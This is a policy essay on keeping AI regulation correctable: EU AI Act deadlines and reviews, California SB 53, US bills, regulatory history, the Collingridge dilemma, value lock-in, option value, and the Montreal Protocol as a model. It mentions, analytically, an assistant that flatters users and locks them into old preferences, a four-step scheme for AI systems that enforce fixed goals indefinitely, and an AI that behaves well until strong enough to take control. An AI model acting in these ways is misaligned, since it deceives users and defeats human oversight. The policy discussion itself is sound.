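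The review identified one gap: AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or depicts the sexual abuse of children. Seven weeks later the amending law banned such AI, with effect from 2 December 2026. Legislators were already negotiating that law when the report came out, so the review accounts for little of the speed.

The European Commission's *Article 112* sets later deadlines for larger questions. The Commission has until August 2028 to consider new high-risk areas and whether the AI Office, its enforcement unit, has enough power. It will review the whole Act in 2029. Both reviews then recur every four years, which is very slow compared with capabilities that double within months.

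### Why the high-risk rules are late

The high-risk rules cover, for example, AI that screens job applicants or decides who receives welfare benefits. Companies can show compliance by following technical standards written by independent bodies. Keeping the technical detail out of the statute should make it easier to update, but the standards were late, and legislators then postponed the rules.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the rules start only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing* gives the waiting periods and the latest possible start dates. Legislators dropped the condition but kept those dates.

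| Type of AI | Original start | Commission's proposal | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, or 2 December 2027 if earlier | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, or 2 August 2028 if earlier | 2 August 2028 |

The proposal would have put a real trigger into law, but it left companies unsure when their duties would begin. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), from a British society for technology lawyers, warned that the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), from an Irish law firm, advised clients to keep preparing because nobody knew when the standards would be ready or whether the proposal would pass. The final law was published on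 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026), from a Spanish law firm, described the timing as "at the very last minute".

This could have been an adaptation to evidence or a response to pressure. The official explanation is that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. Member states were indeed still choosing their authorities in May 2026. But this evidence concerned the readiness of officials and standards bodies, and nobody had found that AI in hiring or welfare was less risky than legislators had thought.

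The amending law is also meant to reduce the burden on companies and improve competitiveness, and it cites consultations with them. How much lobbying mattered can't be judged from its text. But if missing standards had been the only reason for the delay, legislators could have kept the Commission's condition. Under that condition, the rules for hiring would have started in July 2027 if the Commission had confirmed on 1 January that everything was ready. Now they will start in December 2027 even if the standards arrive early. The delay began as a reasonable response to an administrative failure, but its final length is due more to the wish for fixed dates and lighter burdens.

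Some effects of the delay will outlast it. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling identical copies. Suppose a labour ministry in an EU country buys an AI system in November 2027 to decide who gets income support. It would have until August 2030 to comply, because public authorities have a final deadline, but a private employer's hiring system could stay exempt indefinitely. The delay also rewarded companies that had put off preparing in the hope of a delay and penalised those that had spent money to be ready, so fewer may prepare in time for the next deadline.

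The same law strengthened enforcement by setting out the AI Office's powers over AI systems whose makers also developed the underlying model. The office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover. It can also make a company's promises binding and reopen the case if the facts change materially, which lets it adapt its requirements for one company without a change in the law.

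### California and Washington

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, passed in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and reserves its strictest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. At the usual growth rate, frontier training runs cover that tenfold gap in only about 15 to 20 months.

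According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill doesn't prescribe particular safety standards. Large developers must publish how, if at all, they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They can therefore improve their methods without waiting for legislators, but they can also weaken them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

SB 53 requires an annual review of who it covers. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no report filed yet.

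The department can only advise, so it can't exempt a company or bring a new one under the law on its own, and the Legislature can ignore its advice. Its duty to recommend changes covers only those definitions, although the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

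President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was easier to revise than either law. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and told the Commerce Department to keep the technical conditions up to date. President Trump revoked the order, and with it the threshold, on the first day of his new term in January 2025, without having to show that the threshold was wrong or get a vote in Congress.

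The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives, would put the same 10^26 figure into a statute, which a president can't revoke alone. The bill counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It would also direct a federal centre to monitor progress towards "key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence", which would give the government something like a set of signposts.

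### Duties that depend on a measurement

A compute threshold is already a kind of trigger, but it responds to how a developer trains a model rather than to changes in the economy. In the summer of 2026, three House Democrats introduced a bill that would tie a tax on major AI companies to the unemployment rate. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that these companies would pay either 2 percent of the value of their tokens, the small units of data that models process, or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, whichever is more. The rates would rise automatically if unemployment exceeded 5 percent. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and childcare.

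A single company would find it very hard to manipulate the national unemployment rate, and Congress wouldn't have to agree on a response in the middle of a crisis. Starting with a low tax rate is also sensible, because the government would have to set up the tax before it needed much revenue.

The unemployment rate is a less convincing signpost. A recession unrelated to AI would also raise the tax. The rate also leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so it could understate the damage. A better trigger might combine unemployment with job losses in the occupations most exposed to AI, though companies and unions would argue about which occupations those were.

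Other proposals would supply the necessary data, though officials would still have to decide how to use it. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills in the year to March 2026 that aimed to assess or address AI's effects on jobs. One of them, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would improve tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, improve forecasts for affected occupations, and commission a study of rapid retraining.

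### How often do regulators revise rules as planned?

Other fields have much longer experience with promised reviews, and most of it is discouraging. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined 32 American initiatives for revising rules, mostly in health, safety or the environment. Only five qualified as *planned adaptation*, which requires an advance commitment to reconsider a rule and an organised effort to gather new evidence for that purpose.

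More than half of the cases failed because the researchers couldn't confirm that the initiative had taken place or had led to substantive changes. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In the other failures, some agencies changed rules without studying their effects, while others evaluated their rules but didn't use the results to change them. Staff at the road safety agency, for example, knew of no case in which its many evaluations had been used to adjust a rule. The five successes dealt with air pollution, aviation safety, medicines, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. McCray and colleagues had searched for promising cases, so the share of successes among ordinary rules is probably lower.

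McCray and colleagues' best example is air pollution. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards every five years. The agency missed deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents had sued. Even so, the reviews changed policy. Regulators first measured all airborne particles, then focused on those smaller than 10 micrometres and later 2.5, as research showed that small particles did the most harm. Congress had paid for much of that research with the coming reviews in mind. By the estimates the paper cites, controlling these particles produced about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation.

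In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but doesn't write the rules. Congress made it independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the regulator of resisting the board's advice. Authorities have carried out more than 80 percent of its recommendations.

In all five cases, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. California has a similar division between its department and the Legislature. In the EU, the Commission both conducts the yearly review and decides whether to change the high-risk list, so it may be reluctant to find fault with its own choices. The scientific panel could take over the review.

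Revising the AI Act also requires better evidence than a database of news stories. The Commission expects some to come from *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision, and the amending law allows the AI Office to run one for the whole EU. But companies choose whether to join, so a sandbox may reveal little about the careless ones. An investigator modelled on the aviation board and required to examine every serious AI incident would fill that gap.

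### Flexibility or certainty?

McCray and colleagues found that regulators had good reasons to leave old rules alone. A rule that may soon disappear is hard to enforce against a company, frequent changes can look like weakness, and reviews cost money. They suspected that companies often prefer a bad rule to a changing one, and that public-interest groups fear losing to richer opponents each time a rule is reopened. Citizens need stability too, because if an AI system refuses someone a benefit, that person has to know which rights apply that year.

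How flexible a rule should be depends on whom it affects. Only a few companies train models near the compute thresholds, and they employ lawyers and plan their training runs months ahead. They could cope with a new threshold every year if they had six months' notice. The high-risk rules affect hospitals, employers and thousands of small software firms, and changing a deadline nine days before it arrives is a serious problem for them. Those rules should change rarely and on dates fixed well in advance.

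Making rules easy to tighten and hard to relax would work badly as a general principle, because companies would resist every new rule if they expected it to be permanent. Some of the American air standards became stricter after review and others became looser, which gave both sides a reason to take part. Rules that are harder to relax do suit an emergency power over a single model, since a missed danger can do more harm than an unnecessary duty.

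## What keeps correction possible over decades?

Regulators can keep correcting a rule for decades only if people can still change the thing it governs. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why this gets harder with time, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that many writers cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work, including his remedies.

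Suppose a labour ministry hires an AI company in 2027 to decide claims for income support. At first, the ministry could cancel the contract within a month, but it has hardly any evidence that something is wrong. By 2035 it knows the system wrongly rejects people with unusual careers. But the staff who used to decide claims have retired, and every local office depends on the company's software.

Shen (2026) argues that AI worsens the dilemma because developers update it rapidly, its workings are opaque, it spreads across many sectors, and one failure can set off others. People would take longer to understand AI because it is opaque, and they would depend on it sooner because it spreads rapidly.

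Collingridge recommended choosing decisions that are easy to undo. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its *control cost*. From cases such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, he drew four warning signs that this cost will be high: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. AI data centres have most of these features, but the models that run in them are much easier to replace. The ministry could keep its control cost down by storing its records in a format any supplier can read, signing contracts for two years instead of twenty, and having people decide a tenth of the claims.

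Collingridge also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners feared shortages, so they built power stations for generous forecasts of demand. Customers then used the plentiful power, and the forecasts seemed right. The same could happen with data centres if spare capacity makes AI cheap and attracts uses that come to depend on it.

His remedies have a political weakness. Genus and Stirling point out that he didn't explain how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how to give those people influence over more powerful groups. He also wanted interest groups to share power, each with a veto. A veto could block a bad contract in 2027, but if the contract were signed anyway, the AI company could use its own veto to keep it in 2035.

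### How AI could become hard to change

Lock-in can come from ordinary dependence. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, notes that infrastructure and supply chains are costly to change once they exist, and that institutions and ways of thinking can also become locked in. The Government Office for Science lists human dependence on AI among the risks that could cause significant harm even if AI capabilities don't improve dramatically.

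Dependence can also make people worse at noticing when something needs to change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models an assistant that adapts closely to its user. As the user comes to trust it and uses it more, the assistant gains influence, and it then holds the user to the old preferences it has learned. Flattery makes this "trust trap" worse by hiding the gap between what the user now wants and what the assistant provides. This result comes from a model, not from observing real users, but the ministry's staff could fall into a similar trap after approving thousands of sensible recommendations in a row.

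*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) recommends evaluating such dependencies before they become hard to reverse. The ministry could do this by deciding one week's claims without AI each year and recording how long it takes.

*All Watched Over* (2026), a blog essay, disputes the view that competition will force everyone to hand control to AI. It argues that people, institutions and legislators can choose how to trade efficiency against safety and autonomy. This is convincing for a ministry, which has no competitors, but an insurer whose rivals have halved their costs has less choice unless a law applies to all insurers.

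Concentrated power is a second route to lock-in. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems that always obeyed replaced them, a small group could hold on to power against almost everyone else's wishes.

In the most extreme case, AI systems would preserve a set of goals indefinitely. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained how this might work in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), and the philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It would take four steps:

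1. Train an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that system power over the AI and robots that serve as army and police.
3. Store copies of it in several places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that newer systems still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two countries could use much the same method to make a treaty permanent.

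Finnveden and colleagues say lock-in happens when the range of likely long-run outcomes suddenly becomes much narrower, even if society keeps changing within that range. This definition therefore covers rulers who could change course but never will, and is broader than the one a planner would use.

### Would it last?

MacAskill argues that AI might make some arrangements permanent, even though almost everything people have set up has eventually changed. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Rulers have so far died, failed to control what the next generation believed, and faced new technologies and foreign rivals. AI might remove all these sources of change. He isn't confident that this will happen, but his personal estimate is that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be,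 mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book on the long-term future, the economist Robin Hanson disputes the view that AI could lock in one set of values permanently. He argues that firms, cities and nations can also last almost indefinitely, yet their values change, and that software decays even though anyone can copy it perfectly. A permanent regime would need a power that both kept its values stable and took over the world, and Hanson doubts that any AI system will get far enough ahead of the others to do so.

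Hanson is right that a long life doesn't guarantee stable values. The method that Finnveden and colleagues describe relies instead on comparing each new system with a saved original. Firms have no such check, because they can't consult an exact copy of their founder. But the comparison works only if people can reliably give an AI system a goal, and nobody knows how to do that yet. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a chain in which each AI system refuses to help build a successor unless the successor carries the same guarantee, and predicts that this would be even harder than steering a single system. The original might also be unable to judge a successor far more capable than itself.

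A permanent lock-in would require much better control of AI than anyone has now, but researchers are trying to develop that control to make AI safer. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a technique for locking good principles into AI could also lock in bad ones. It would probably also limit people's ability to change an AI system's goals, which they may need to do to prevent accidents.

Even some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is thin. Holden Karnofsky calls his own earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes MacAskill's comparison of society to molten glass, which people can shape now but which will later harden. But an arrangement that nobody could change for thirty years would be bad enough, and ordinary dependence could produce one, so planners don't have to settle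 what could last for millions of years.

Hanson's other objection, which matters more for policy, is that any central power strong enough to prevent lock-in could also cause it. MacAskill recognises part of this problem, which he calls the "lock-in paradox". He thinks people must make some institutions permanent to stop worse things from becoming permanent. The danger is smaller if they make only a procedure for change permanent and leave its results open.

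### What is it worth to wait?

Suppose the ministry could close its claims offices and let AI decide every claim. The step is irreversible and equally likely to gain £100 million or lose £80 million (invented figures). Taking it now is worth £10 million on average, because half of 100 minus half of 80 is 10.

The ministry could instead wait a year and watch how the system performs elsewhere, at a cost of 15. If the results are good, it takes the step and gains 100, and if they are bad, it does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth half of 100, less the cost of 15, which is 35. The extra 25 is the value of keeping the option open.

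This assumes that the ministry can still take the step a year later. If there is a chance *p* that the opportunity disappears, waiting is worth:

(1 − p) × 50 − 15

At *p* = 50 percent, this comes to 10, so waiting has lost its advantage. The advantage also disappears if the ministry learns too little, or if a mistake becomes cheap enough:

| Change to the example | Act now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
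| None | 10 | 35 |
| The opportunity has a 50 percent chance of disappearing | 10 | 10 |
| The year's evidence points the right way only 72 percent of the time | 10 | 10 |
| A mistake costs 30 instead of 80 | 35 | 35 |

The third row shows the risk of waiting for more evidence. Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological weapons, for example, took time and money and still gave an ambiguous result. The last row supports Collingridge. If the ministry keeps enough staff to reopen the offices, so that a mistake costs less than 30, trying the system now is better than waiting.

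The same arithmetic can favour waiting or acting now. The ministry should wait before closing its offices, because somebody will still be selling AI next year. Now suppose that two governments are considering an agreement to limit AI. The gains and losses are the same, but there is a 60 percent chance that one government will pull ahead within a year and lose interest. Waiting is then worth only 5, so they should sign now. Fin Moorhouse similarly argues in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* that some mutually beneficial deals depend on nobody knowing how things will turn out. Two countries with equal chances of winning might agree to share the gains, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

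People also disagree about which step is irreversible. Those who fear losing control of AI think it is continued development, and those who fear a permanent world authority think it is the restrictions, so each side wants to wait before taking the step it fears. Both sides can appeal to option value, so settling the disagreement requires comparing how hard each step would be to undo. A one-year limit on training runs is fairly easy to undo. Releasing a powerful open-weight model isn't, and neither is creating an authority with its own army of AI systems.

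### A treaty that corrects itself

Governments have been correcting the Montreal Protocol of 1987 for decades. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol before scientists had settled what caused the hole.

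The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. But it also contained a procedure for doing more. At least every four years, the members must reassess the controls with the help of expert panels. The panels cover the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics, so governments learn whether substitutes are available as well as how bad the damage is.

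Members can then tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list without asking every national parliament to ratify the change. They try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The change normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice.

They soon used this power, agreeing in 1990 to phase out the main CFCs by 2000 and in 1992 to move the deadline for developed countries to 1996. Members have now phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if countries keep to the rules, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

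The procedure has limits. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been higher than expected since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. No government had reported the violation, and scientists detected it through air measurements only after several years.

Adding a new chemical is also slower than tightening a deadline, because each country has to ratify the amendment. Industry replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members agreed to control them, but the United States didn't ratify the amendment until 2022.

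### Would the same design work for AI?

Some of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed also exist for AI. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and a small number now make the leading AI models and the chips they need. The protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay outside it, and governments could restrict sales of AI chips in the same way. An AI treaty could also copy the protocol's procedure for tightening limits. It could list the quantities it controls, such as the computing power used in a training run, and let members tighten the limits in six months without new ratification.

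Other conditions don't hold for AI. Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and didn't care which gas produced it, so companies could switch to substitutes. With AI, the dangerous ability is often the one customers are paying for. A model that finds software weaknesses for defenders can also find them for attackers.

Governments would also find it much harder to check compliance than with CFCs. Scientists can detect CFCs in the air without a company's permission, whereas METR depended on Anthropic for access to its research and permission to publish the evidence. A country that secretly kept making CFCs could earn some money, while one that secretly kept improving its AI might hope for a decisive military advantage.

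The four years between ozone assessments would also be too long for AI, since abilities that double within months would far outgrow any limit in that time. The ozone layer slowly recovers by itself once emissions stop, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

A treaty on AI would therefore need assessments every few months and inspectors with a right of access to data centres and companies' records. The *International AI Safety Report* already reviews the evidence for governments, but no treaty obliges them to change a limit in response. The procedure alone may not be enough. People study the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded, but climate negotiators have achieved far less despite having regular scientific assessments since 1990.

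### How far ahead can scenarios reach?

The Thames plan runs to 2100, but the Government Office for Science stops its full AI scenarios at 2030 and adds only short outlooks to 2040. Even for 2030, it concentrates on broad outcomes, such as which mental tasks people will still do better than AI, and doesn't track individual models because such details could soon be out of date.

This caution is reasonable. Suppose two analysts agree on what AI can do at the end of 2026, but one expects its time horizon to double every seven months and the other every four. Their estimates would differ by a factor of about 35 by the end of 2030 and about 260,000 by the end of 2040, so neither estimate for 2040 would be useful. The office also points out that the future could move from one scenario into another. Five scenarios for 2030 and the same five for the following decade give 25 possible sequences.

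Scenario writers can look further ahead by assuming that the difficulty does not arise. The AI Futures Project's scenario runs to 2040, but in it governments hold back superintelligence until then.

Scenarios for 2040 are more useful for testing commitments than for describing AI. The labour ministry could list everything it plans to sign or build that will still bind it in 2040, such as a pension promise, a long contract or a law that gives a company exclusive rights. It could then ask who could change each one under each of the five scenarios, and what that would cost. However capable AI becomes, the ministry shouldn't let a single supplier own the only usable copy of its records.

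### What if there is no time to adjust?

Very rapid progress could make this approach fail, because people need time to notice and correct mistakes. Some researchers think AI could produce a century of technological progress in ten years. At that pace, the four years between ozone assessments would contain forty years of ordinary progress, and the two years that the ministry needs to build a payment system would contain twenty.

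Sarma and colleagues admit that much of the preparation they recommend could come too late, but they see this as a reason to act urgently rather than give up. That is reasonable for measures a government can finish in time, such as the ministry's flat payments through the tax system, but it doesn't help with a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate.

Offices, hospitals and courts will also change more slowly than AI research, which may give the ministry more time to respond to job losses. AI could speed up the response too, for instance by reading every complaint about the claims system the day it arrives. But if the ministry relies on AI to find the faults of AI, it risks falling into the trust trap when it has the least time to check.

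Governments could also slow AI development until their institutions can keep up, since the pace depends partly on what companies and governments choose to do. But slowing down has drawbacks, such as delaying medical advances that could help people who are ill now, and it works only if the main developers take part.

These replies do little against an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control. Only safeguards already in place would help then, so governments would have to adopt them while the evidence was still weak. People who consider such a takeover very unlikely would have to accept the burdens of those safeguards anyway.

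A temporary limit on the most capable systems could narrow this disagreement. If the limit expires after a year unless governments renew it, a mistake does less harm, and in the ministry's example, acting was better than waiting once the potential harm from a mistake was small enough. But the limit could lapse while the danger remained, perhaps after a year in which nothing seemed to go wrong.
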